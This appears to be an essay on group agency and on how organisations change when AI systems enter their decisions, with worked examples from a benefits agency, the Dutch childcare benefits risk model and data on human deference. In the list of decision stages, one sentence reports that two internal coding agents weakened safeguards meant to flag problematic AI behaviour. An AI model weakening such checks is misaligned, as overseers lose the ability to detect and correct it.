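# Do organisations that build AI into their decisions become different group agents?

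## What makes an organisation an agent

A group agent is an organised collective, such as a firm, a court or a public body, that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. Its members, the people who hold roles in it, form those beliefs and goals through a decision procedure, the rules and routines that turn what members think into the organisation's own judgements and actions. Philosophers disagree about whether group agents exist, and those who think they do have mostly had in mind organisations in which people did all the thinking. Many organisations now give part of that work to AI systems, which assess cases, combine several people's assessments or carry out the resulting decisions. To tell whether this makes an organisation a different agent, one first needs to know what made it an agent when it relied only on people.

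For example, a public benefits agency pays money to people on low incomes, and sometimes it overpays a claimant who has not reported her wages. It must then decide whether to demand the money back. Three officials read the file, and each judges whether there was undeclared income, whether the amount is large enough to matter, and whether the agency should raise a debt, meaning formally demand repayment. A week later, the agency sends the claimant a letter asking for £2,300. She would still owe the money if all three officials resigned that afternoon. It is natural to say that the agency believes it overpaid her and wants the money back, but philosophers disagree about whether this is literally true.

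### Three conditions

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent by three conditions, which go back to joint work with Philip Pettit. An intentional agent has at least:

- representational states, which encode how things are (its beliefs);
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its desires or goals);
- a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of those states, so that it pursues its goals in line with its beliefs.

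"Intentional" is used here as a technical term for anything with states that are about something, and has little to do with doing things on purpose. Such states are called "attitudes", whether a person or an organisation has them. In List's example, someone wants a cup of tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen, and goes there. The desire and the belief together explain why they go.

If the benefits agency has beliefs, the obvious place to look for them is the file, which now records undeclared earnings from March to June. But an organisation can store a sentence without believing it. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) imagines a man who owns the Encyclopaedia Britannica but knows no English. He has its information only in a sense too weak to count as belief, because he can't use it. An entry that nobody consulted would also fall short of a belief, but the rest of the agency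 acts on this one. The payments office lowers next month's payment, the letter cites the entry, and the lawyers defend it if the claimant appeals.

The benefits agency's goals are easier to identify, because statute and budget commit it to paying people what the law allows and recovering any overpayment. Its goals also show in what staff do when a first attempt fails. If a repayment letter comes back unopened, they try another address, and after that they deduct the money from later payments. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) counts people as a group agent only if they show this sort of flexibility, pursuing shared goals across varied scenarios. The agency also has the capacity to act, which it does whenever an official posts a letter or changes a payment in its name.

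So an organisation counts as an agent if we identify beliefs by what they do, regardless of what they consist of. Philosophers call this view functionalism, and List explicitly relies on it. On this view, agents can run on biological hardware, as people and animals do, on electronic hardware, or on social hardware, where people acting in their roles do a job that neurons do in a human brain. A reader who rejects functionalism will therefore reject group agents without needing the more intricate arguments.

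### Decision structures and stances

The three conditions leave open how the acts of employees become acts of the organisation. Peter French's answer, in 1979, was that they do so through the corporation's internal decision structure. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes this structure as an organisational flow chart and a set of corporate decision-making rules. Together these subordinate and combine what individuals intend and do into a corporate decision, so the same events can also be described as acts of the corporation. Suppose official B at a benefits agency ticks a box. Given B's post, and a rule that two ticks out of three make a finding, it may also be true that the agency has found undeclared income. The agency's finding is about income even if B ticked the box to get home by five.

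Manuel Velasquez raised what Fourie calls the strongest sustained objection. He argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation merely carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. He later added that a person has intrinsic intentionality, because beliefs and purposes literally reside in a person's conscious mind, while a corporation has only as-if intentionality. Either we describe the corporation by analogy with a person, or someone declares, as lawyers often do, that we are to treat it as though it had a mind.

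How serious this objection is depends on why one ascribes beliefs in the first place. Dennett does it to predict behaviour, and his example is a chess-playing computer. An opponent could try to predict its next move from the physical stance, by tracing the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. An opponent taking the design stance would follow the program step by step, assuming that nothing breaks down, but by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to do this. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent ascribes to the computer the goal of winning and some information about the board, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to make it. The prediction is the same whether or not the computer *really* has beliefs, and Dennett is content to call them belief-analogues or "Intentional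 whatnots". The choice of stance is pragmatic, so a repairman can take a different stance from the opponent without contradicting them.

People often take this stance towards organisations. An adviser helping the claimant might reason that the benefits agency believes she earned £2,300 in the spring, wants only what the law allows it, and has not seen the letter in which her employer took the wages back. The adviser can then predict, without having met any of the agency's officials, that it will drop the demand once it sees the letter.

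But if the beliefs are only a device for prediction, Velasquez can accept all of this and call it as-if intentionality. List therefore asks for more than Dennett does. On an interpretivist account, being an agent just *is* being successfully interpretable as one. For List, successful interpretation is evidence that the thing meets the three conditions, and meeting them is what makes it an agent. The evidence gets its force from this argument:

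1. We cannot make sense of what certain organised collectives do unless we ascribe intentional attitudes to them.
2. If we cannot explain how a thing behaves without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for thinking that it has the property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for thinking that those collectives are intentional agents.

The general principle in step 2 is the same one that leads people to believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields, and the justification it gives is provisional because theories get revised. Step 1 is partly an empirical claim about the social sciences. Economists model firms as rational actors, and a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human being does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The argument also excludes many groups.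 The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because nobody explains anything by treating them as one. Workers on strike and villagers who build something together are not group agents either, because they act jointly but each person remains the agent of his or her own part. An organisation with internal quarrels can still be an agent, as long as an observer needs to treat it as one to explain what it does.

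These examples are not conclusive. An economist who models a firm as a single rational actor has shown that the model is useful, but not that it is indispensable. On an older view, all such talk is shorthand. H. D. Lewis held in 1948 that only individuals act and answer for their actions, and that to speak of a collective as acting is at most to abbreviate a sum of individual acts. On this view, "the benefits agency believes she had undeclared income" is short for a claim about officials that could, with enough patience, be written out in full. That is a fair challenge, but its defenders are committed to there being such a full version. The obvious candidate is that the benefits agency believes whatever most of the responsible officials believe.

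### The discursive dilemma

The letter *p* stands for "income was undeclared", *q* for "the amount is material" and *d* for "the benefits agency should raise a debt". Everyone accepts the rule that *d* holds exactly when both *p* and *q* do. The officials judge as follows.

| | *p*: income was undeclared | *q*: the amount is material | *d*: raise a debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | yes | yes | yes |
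| Official B | yes | no | no |
| Official C | no | yes | no |
| Majority on each question | yes | yes | no |

Each official is consistent, but the majority's judgments contradict one another. The majority accepts that the income was undeclared, that the amount is material, and that these two facts suffice for a debt, but it rejects the debt. This happens because A and B form the majority for *p*, A and C form the majority for *q*, and only A is in both.

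The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the pattern in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. It can arise, for instance, when a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Pettit (2003) renamed it the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, because it can arise for any group that reasons from shared considerations and is more a hard choice than a paradox. The group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgements consistent and sometimes overrule the majority.

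The questions can also come up at different times. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and in September has to vote on whether to cut spending on everything else. Its earlier decisions bear on the September vote, but the majority may well not vote for what follows from them. Any organisation that records its decisions and has to stand by them eventually ends up in this position.

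Could a cleverer voting rule avoid the trouble? List and Pettit proved that none can, given some modest-looking demands. They assume that each member's judgements are complete (for every proposition at issue, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from what he or she already accepts, so far as it is at issue). They want the group's judgements to have the same three properties. And they put three conditions on the procedure that leads from the members' judgements to the group's:

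- Universal domain: the procedure must work for every possible combination of members' judgements, as long as each member is rational in the sense just given.
- Anonymity: it must not matter who holds which view. If two members swap all their judgements, the group's judgements stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what the members judge about that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

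According to the theorem, no procedure satisfies all these conditions if the group has at least two members and must judge two independent propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

The proof for three officials is short. Since everyone accepts the rule for debts, we can treat *d* as another way of writing "*p* and *q*". In the table, *p*, *q* and not-*d* have exactly two supporters each: A and B for *p*, A and C for *q*, B and C for not-*d*. Anonymity means it does not matter which two, so systematicity requires the benefits agency to accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it holds *p*, *q* and not-*d*, which is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it has refused not-*d*, so completeness requires it to accept *d*. But *p* follows from *d*, and it has refused *p*. The procedure therefore fails on this table, which universal domain requires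 it to handle.

Working organisations do reach verdicts, so they must be giving something up. List and Pettit go through the options. A group could hope that its members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then reproduces the judgements of the person in the middle. Our officials cannot be ordered this way, because *p* requires C to be at an end, *q* requires B to be, and *d* requires A to be, and a line has only two ends. The group could instead make one person the authority, but this gives up anonymity and much of the point of having three officials read the file. It could also demand a larger majority. With *k* questions, a group will never contradict itself if it accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do.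 For three questions the threshold is more than two thirds, which in a panel of three means unanimity, and the benefits agency in the table above would then have no view about anything. Finally, the group could tolerate contradictions or refuse to draw conclusions, but neither is really feasible for an office that has to either send the letter or not send it.

The remaining option is to give up systematicity, which is less drastic than it sounds. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on each premise separately and accepts whatever conclusion follows, without counting votes on the conclusion. The benefits agency accepts *p* and *q* by two to one each and therefore raises the debt, even though two of its three officials think it should not.

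A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. Pettit describes an employee-owned company whose three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss bearable. Each worker thinks exactly one condition fails, and each picks a different one. Each condition therefore has a two-to-one majority, so the premise-based procedure commits the company to the sacrifice even though all three workers oppose it.

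A group could also give priority to the conclusion. The benefits agency would then raise no debt and would have to take back its judgement on *p* or on *q*, though the votes do not settle which. So someone who knew everything that A, B and C think about the case would still need to know the agency's procedure to know what the agency thinks. The simple version of the shorthand view therefore fails, because "the benefits agency judges that *d*" cannot be translated into "most officials judge that *d*". The group's judgements may still supervene on those of its members, meaning that they cannot change unless something about the members does, but the members' judgements on a question do not by themselves settle the group's judgement on that question. Pettit says that a group which enforces consistency at the group level "collectivizes reason", and thinks that such groups have minds of their own.

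### Getting rid of group agents

In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Lars Moen (2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusions realists draw from it. As an eliminativist, he holds that talk of group agents is at best a metaphorical shorthand, and an unhelpful one, because it hides what the members are doing. The dilemma arises only if members vote sincerely, and they often have a reason not to.

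Suppose that B and C care most about sparing the claimant a debt, and know both that the procedure is premise-based and how the others will vote. B votes no on *p* despite believing that the income was undeclared, and C votes no on *q* despite believing that the amount is material. Both premises now fail by two to one, so no debt follows, though either lie would have been enough. If B and C instead care most about getting the premises right, and the procedure counts only votes on the conclusion, they have an incentive to vote for a debt they oppose so that the verdict fits their views on *p* and *q*. Moen runs the comparison for a committee deciding on an academic's tenure, adds a third procedure that picks the consistent set of judgements nearest to the members' own, and gets the same result each time. The group's judgements depend on what its members care about, whichever rule it uses to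 repair contradictions.

Once B and C have voted this way, the benefits agency also has on record that there was no undeclared income and that the amount was immaterial, although most of its officials believe the opposite on each point. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that an agent's beliefs are mostly true and respond to evidence. An adviser who treated these findings as beliefs would therefore expect new payslips to change them, but they would not change, because B's no vote was not based on the payslips.

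Realists knew about strategic voting, and Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed two ways of getting members to prefer voting sincerely. On Moen's reading, they half admit that neither can be relied on, so this defence is weak. A better one starts from how modest the realist argument was. List claims only a provisional justification, and only for collectives whose behaviour we cannot explain otherwise. Moen's committee members know each other's votes and care a great deal about the result, and some committees are surely like that. But officials who decide strangers' cases, and who must write down reasons that a tribunal may read, probably have less motive to lie about *p* and less idea of how their colleagues will vote. This is a guess, and settling it would take evidence of how officials actually vote.

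Organisations also make commitments and honour them, which a story about one vote leaves out. According to *Five elements of group agency*, a group agent can do this because it speaks through an authorised spokesperson or a voice that its members construct. Suppose the benefits agency agrees that the claimant may repay £50 a month. Two years later, staff who never saw the file are still taking £50 and no more. An eliminativist can correctly point out that each of them has private reasons for following the rules, but nobody would predict the £50 from those reasons.

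Moen does show that having a premise-based procedure on paper is not enough to make an organisation an agent. If the members can steer the procedure to whatever result they like, it is no longer useful to attribute beliefs to the organisation, and it is better to ask what B and C wanted. Agency here seems to be a matter of degree. The more an organisation's procedure, when applied to honest judgements, determines what it concludes and does, the stronger the case for calling it an agent. For an ordinary benefits agency, the case looks reasonably good.

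### Intentional agents and moral agents

None of this makes the benefits agency a moral agent, which List treats as a more demanding status. Dennett illustrates how little an intentional agent needs with a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict which way it will go by crediting it with a belief about the cat and a desire for the cheese. Nobody thinks the mouse does wrong when it takes the cheese. Adult humans, unlike the mouse, can reason about what they ought to do. An organisation might meet all three conditions for an intentional agent and find overpayments with great ingenuity, yet be unable to consider whether it is fair to demand £2,300 from someone who has nothing. Meeting those conditions doesn't settle whether it can also have the moral understanding and control that make blame appropriate.

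Legal standing is also a separate matter. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, a formal status that lets an entity hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn child has legal personhood but not legal agency. A corporation owns property, signs contracts and sues in its own name, whether or not philosophers accept that groups are agents. Even eliminativists need not deny that organisations can be responsible for what they do. In a separate article, Moen again denies that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict or explain what they do, but leaves open that we may be right to hold some of them responsible.

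## Where AI enters an organisation's decisions and how far people follow it

At the benefits agency, people did every step. Someone pulled the file, three officials read it, and someone posted the letter. An organisation can hand any of these steps to an AI system and leave the rest unchanged. An embedded AI system is one whose outputs regularly enter the decision procedure. How much difference such a system makes depends on where its outputs enter and what staff do with them.

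### Seven places in a decision

A decision about an overpayment has at least seven places where an AI system could do some of the work:

1. Choosing cases. The system scores every claim for the risk of error, and officials read only the files with the highest scores. They still decide each case they read, and managers decide how many files there is time for. Nobody decides anything about the other claimants, whose payments simply continue.
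2. Supplying evidence. The system condenses an eighty-page file into one page. Officials still judge whether there was undeclared income, but they judge it from that page. If the page omits the letter in which the employer took the wages back, three careful officials will all get it wrong.
3. Judging a premise. The system compares wage records with the claim and enters "yes" for undeclared income, which leaves officials to judge only whether the amount is material. Under a premise-based procedure, that "yes" now does the work that a majority of officials used to do.
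4. Combining judgements. Three officials write opinions, and the system drafts a single finding from them. People supply all the inputs, but in the discursive dilemma the same nine votes produce a debt or no debt depending on the rule for combining them. Unless someone has chosen the rule, the draft settles that as well.
5. Recommending or making the final decision. The system may propose a debt for an official to accept or reject, or it may raise the debt itself, as the software behind Australia's Robodebt scheme did. In the Netherlands, according to the Dutch government's register of algorithms, software now assesses childcare benefit automatically, and an official can calculate the amount by hand if necessary. People then decide the rules and the exceptions.
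6. Carrying the decision out. The system writes the letter, picks the date and starts the deductions. People have decided that the claimant owes the money, but how soon she loses it, and whether anyone tries a second address first, may be up to the system.
7. Checking the result. The system goes through closed cases and marks doubtful ones for a supervisor, who decides whether to reopen them. Other AI systems can interfere with this step too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

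People often describe such arrangements as having a human in the loop. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) applies the idea in its glossary both to systems that select cases for human review and to systems that give a human information or suggested outcomes. The two kinds of system leave people with quite different amounts of influence. An official may have complete control over how to decide a case but no control over which cases are sent for review. An AI system used early in the process is also easy to overlook, because the record will show that an official decided every case.

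### From the street to the system

Ordinary software was used in several of these places long before current AI systems existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces its use in two parts of the Dutch state, one that paid student grants and one that enforced traffic law.

Both began as street-level bureaucracies, where the officials who deal with the public have real discretion over who gets what. Grants officials sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

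Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials still formally assessed each application, but they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 completed the move to what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. Staff typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear too. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff design the system, manage it, or answer questions and objections from the public.

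Traffic enforcement changed more abruptly. A police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras recorded the offence and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances.

One benefit of an expert system is that it can't be influenced by seeing who has come by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies which found that full support from such systems made decisions legally much sounder. But discretion moved to the system's designers, who had to settle what a vague legal term meant before the software could apply it. When they turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading of a rule causes more wrong decisions than a street-level official's,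 because the software applies it to every case of that kind.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large "decision-making factories" that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework. It fits best where the law has an if-then form, and they leave open whether teaching or nursing will change in the same way. The software they describe followed rules that somebody had written. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think AI in public bodies is best viewed as a continuation of the same process. They seem right about the direction of change, but a model that learns from examples fits the older account less well, because nobody has to decide how much each fact should count.

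### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households through a division called Toeslagen ("allowances"). Toeslagen pays parents an advance before checking their claims and recovers any overpayment later, so an early mistake can grow into a large debt. In 2013 it began using a risk classification model to catch incorrect applications at the advance stage. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) later reconstructed how the model worked, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its report on how Toeslagen used applicants' nationality.

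Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard, which gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Every month the model used the scorecard to give each new or amended application a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. (Toeslagen also described the rule slightly differently, as everything above 0.8, topped up with the next highest.)

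The official who received one of these applications could see what the parent had entered and could contact the parent, but could not see which indicators had produced the score. The official therefore did not know why the model had selected the case. Meanwhile, Toeslagen could hold back the payment, and it usually asked the parent for supporting documents. If the official was satisfied, Toeslagen paid the money, including any arrears. A person judged each selected application, but the family could be left waiting for its money before the official had made that judgement.

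One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The director of Toeslagen told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk score, though never enough by itself to produce a high one. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator was worth either 8 points or −1. Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because foreign nationals must be living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Officials who thought it wrong to treat foreigners as suspect had no opportunity to object, because they saw only that a case had been selected.

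The indicator disappeared in October 2018 because, according to the tax administration, retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that using nationality in this way was discriminatory, and also unlawful because a less intrusive method was available. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other breaches. In July 2017 the tax administration had wrongly told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director conceded that this answer had not been entirely complete.

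The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for supervisory action (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). The gap was much wider for some kinds of check. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports odds ratios, meaning the odds of selection for one group divided by the odds for the other. The ratio for the risk model was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018.

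The nationality indicator does not explain all of that, because the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, including people with a second nationality and many people of foreign descent. Other indicators may have worked as proxies, which are apparently neutral facts that correlate with ethnicity.

The model was also not the only cause of the affair. A team that Toeslagen staff and other tax officials formed in 2013 to pursue organised fraud had an odds ratio of 16.10 in 2014, about twice the model's. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says that the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. The model did not use dual nationality, so that scrutiny must have come from elsewhere.

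Thousands of parents were wrongly labelled as fraudsters in the affair. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, some people lost their homes, and the government fell in 2021. In *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law in running the benefit. *Dutch committee issues scathing report into benefit system* (2020), an Associated Press story published by ClickOnDetroit, reported that a fraud investigation could start from "an administrative error without malicious intent".

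A second parliamentary inquiry into how this happened reported in February 2024. It found that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' summary, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. The model was used to select cases for an organisation that was already treating small errors as fraud. Better selection would have spared some families, but those selected would still have been treated the same way.

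### Measuring whether sign-off matters

Toeslagen could truthfully say that an official reviewed every application the model selected. Whether such a review has any effect depends on what the official would have decided without the AI system, which an ordinary decision log does not record.

The easiest statistic to collect is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI system's output, but it can be very misleading. Suppose three agencies each handle 1,000 cases. In each agency, an AI system recommends "debt" or "no debt", an official signs off, and 970 final decisions match the recommendation.

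| | Agency X | Agency Y | Agency Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone would have agreed with the AI | 970 | 900 | 500 |
| Official alone would have disagreed | 30 | 100 | 500 |
| Final decisions that match the AI | 970 | 970 | 970 |
| Disagreements that ended the AI's way | 0 | 70 | 470 |
| Deference rate | 0% | 70% | 94% |

The deference rate in the last row is the number to look at. Of the cases in which the official alone would have decided otherwise, it is the share in which the final decision follows the AI system anyway. At Agency X the officials decide for themselves and happen to think much as the system does. At Agency Z they would have gone the other way half the time and almost never do. (The table assumes that no official who would have agreed with the AI ends up rejecting its advice.)

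It takes some work to find out what officials would decide unaided, because the same official can't judge a file fresh both with and without the recommendation. One method is to have officials record a decision before they see the recommendation. But people who have written down a view may want to defend it, so this method probably underestimates how much they normally defer.

The other method is to hide the recommendation in a random half of cases and compare the halves. If Agency Y did this, officials would match the hidden recommendations 90% of the time and the visible ones 97%. Seeing the recommendation would therefore remove 7 of the 10 percentage points of disagreement, which is the 70% in the table. If some officials react against the machine and reject advice they would otherwise have agreed with, the method measures only the net effect.

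A high deference rate isn't necessarily bad. Suppose that in Agency Y's 100 disagreements, the AI is right 60 times and the official 40 times. The officials give way 70 times, 50 times when the AI is right and 20 times when it is wrong. They therefore reach the right answer in 70 cases, 50 by giving way and 20 by holding out. The AI alone would have been right in 60, and the officials alone in 40. Had the officials given way 70 times at random, they would have been right in 54 on average. The review is worth having because the officials can tell, better than chance, when the AI is wrong. It doesn't correct the errors that will also occur among the 900 cases where the AI and the official agree.

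The deference rate also covers only the cases that reach an official. In the Dutch case, even an official with a deference rate of zero would have had no influence over which hundred families came up that month. To measure the system's effect on which cases come up, an agency would have to give officials a random sample of all applications, without scores, and see which ones they chose to check.

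### Experiments on deference

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces it back to older, non-AI systems in settings such as aviation, where users missed problems that the system had failed to flag and acted on wrong advice. The benefits agency would make the first error if it never looked at a claim with a low risk score, and the second if an official approved a mistaken debt. There is also evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

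In one randomised experiment, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Those who thought well of AI were also less likely to correct it, but this is weaker evidence of a cause because an experimenter can't assign attitudes at random.

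Given the finding about effort, officials will probably accept more wrong recommendations if accepting one takes a click and rejecting it takes two paragraphs of reasons. The agency can change that by redesigning the sign-off screen, without touching the AI system. It is harder to say how far the result applies to officials, because labelling data for a study is different from deciding whether a stranger owes £2,300, and the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. An official who may have to defend a decision before a tribunal has a reason to check the recommendation carefully, but may also feel safer following it, since a mistake that the software recommended is easier to excuse.

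Some people err the other way and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Organizing Intelligence* (Gonzalez, 2026), a Google DeepMind primer for business leaders, lists this "algorithmic aversion" among the main obstacles to using AI in strategic decisions. The same office can have both aversion and over-reliance, and an average over all staff would hide them. An agency that runs the random comparison should therefore examine the results for each official as well as for the whole group.

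### How much organisations delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on delegation, based on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the total for human labour. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers now seem to get much of that help from agents instead of from colleagues.

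A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, added estimates of how often agents finish a task with no human help. EconoTimes gives the main results:

| Research tasks | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
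| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI made these measurements first-hand, but it also sells the agents. Running time and spending come from usage records, while success is an estimate. In the September analysis an AI classifier made that estimate, so AI was also doing some of the checking. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be entirely due to greater ability. Its statement that it now has an "automated research intern" is an interpretation of figures like these.

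The figures also don't show how often people defer to the agent. When an agent finishes a task without intervention, the researcher may have checked and approved the work, or nobody may have looked at it. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so people were still often steering the longer work.

OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Its usage data fit this, since high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. If an agent recommends dropping a project in one sentence and a manager follows the advice, that sentence can affect the organisation more than a thousand lines of code.

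Gonzalez expects organisations to hand over more to AI agents. In the primer's comparison, people stay involved in every step with low-functioning agents, but with high-functioning ones they mainly set goals and may keep control of particular steps such as payments. This is a forecast from a company that develops such agents, not a measurement of what organisations were doing when the primer appeared in May 2026. Public bodies seem to have moved more slowly. Schmitz and Bryson wrote in 2025 that these bodies had so far used AI sporadically, mostly in separate projects with fixed purposes. A benefits agency is therefore more likely to use a risk model to select files than a team of agents to run its caseload.

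## Whose judgements the organisation's attitudes rest on

When three officials read a claimant's file and vote on it, the file can affect what the benefits agency concludes only by affecting what an official thinks. If all three miss an employer's letter in the file, the agency misses it too. Philosophers of group agency usually assume that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes in some such way. This assumption fails once an AI system settles part of the case, and it isn't obvious what should replace it.

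### Supervenience on members

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit hold that a group agent's attitudes and actions "supervene on the contributions of its members". This means that if the members of two benefits agencies contribute exactly the same things, the two agencies must believe and do the same things. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020) quote and reject this thesis in *Hybrid collective intentionality*.

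List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, distinguishes two versions of the claim:

- Propositionwise supervenience: the members' attitudes on a proposition fix the group's attitude on that same proposition.
- Holistic supervenience: the members' attitudes across a web of connected propositions, perhaps together with other things they contribute, fix the group's attitude on each one.

A small change to the earlier case shows why List and Pettit need the holistic version. Official B accepted that the income was undeclared (*p*) but thought the amount immaterial (not-*q*), and so opposed a debt (*d*). Suppose B comes to doubt *p* as well. B and C still oppose the debt and A still favours it, but *p* now has only one supporter, so under the premise-based procedure the agency drops the debt. Its judgement on *d* depends on what the officials think about *p* and *q*, so one has to look at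 their judgements as whole sets.

List and Pettit conclude that facts about group agents do not readily reduce to facts about individuals, and that a group depends on its members too holistically for anyone to predict its attitudes from theirs. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) calls this inference invalid. The objection seems right about prediction, at least for a panel of three, since anyone who has all the officials' judgements and knows the rule can work out what the agency will conclude. But this dispute is about how to derive the group's attitudes from its members' judgements. If part of the agency's view comes from somewhere else, even a complete list of those judgements will not account for that part.

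### The case-file test

Suppose the agency now has an AI system judge *p* by comparing the claim with the wage records and letters in the file and entering "yes" or "no". The officials no longer open the records. They judge only whether a given sum would be large enough to matter, and software raises a debt when both premises hold. Now suppose there are two versions of one claimant's file, which differ by a single page.

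| | File without the employer's letter | File with the employer's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' view on whether income was undeclared | none | none |
| Officials' view on whether £2,300 would be material | yes | yes |
| Officials' readiness to go by the system's entry | full | full |
| System's entry on *p* | yes | no |
| Agency's decision | raise a debt | no debt |

The agency judges differently in the two cases, although its officials have the same attitudes on every proposition and follow the same rules. The officials' whole sets of judgements are therefore identical, so holistic supervenience fails along with propositionwise supervenience.

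List and Pettit address a related worry, that two groups whose members agree about everything at issue can still reach different judgements if one is democratic and the other dictatorial. They answer that the members will differ after all, for instance in how they are disposed to count votes. In the table, however, the officials' dispositions are the same too. They are disposed to go by whatever the system enters, which leads to a debt with one file and to no debt with the other.

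A better reply is that an official who sees "yes" on the screen will probably come to believe that the income was undeclared, and the two cases will then differ in what a member thinks. This restores supervenience, but not the order of explanation that made it interesting. Brouwer and colleagues point out that supervenience can run in both directions, but two facts cannot each hold in virtue of the other. The old panel's agency believed *p* because its officials did, whereas this official believes *p* because the agency's system has already settled it. If the software sends the letter overnight, no official needs to form a belief about *p*.

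Such cases do not require AI. The philosopher Brian Epstein describes the board of the Massachusetts transport authority, which can decide on subway fares only after a parliamentarian, who is not a board member, has gavelled it into session. Without the gavel, the members' consensus is not a decision, even if they all think it is. Brouwer and colleagues give the example of a company that hires an outside law firm to handle its legal troubles. The law firm's stance is the company's stance, though perhaps nobody at the company could understand it.

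Ordinary software also fails the test. If a program compares two numbers in a file, changing one of them can change the output while everyone's attitudes stay the same. But whoever wrote the program had judged that any gap above a certain figure counts as undeclared income, and the finding about a particular claimant follows from that general judgement and the numbers in the file. With a model that has learned from past cases, perhaps nobody ever made such a general judgement.

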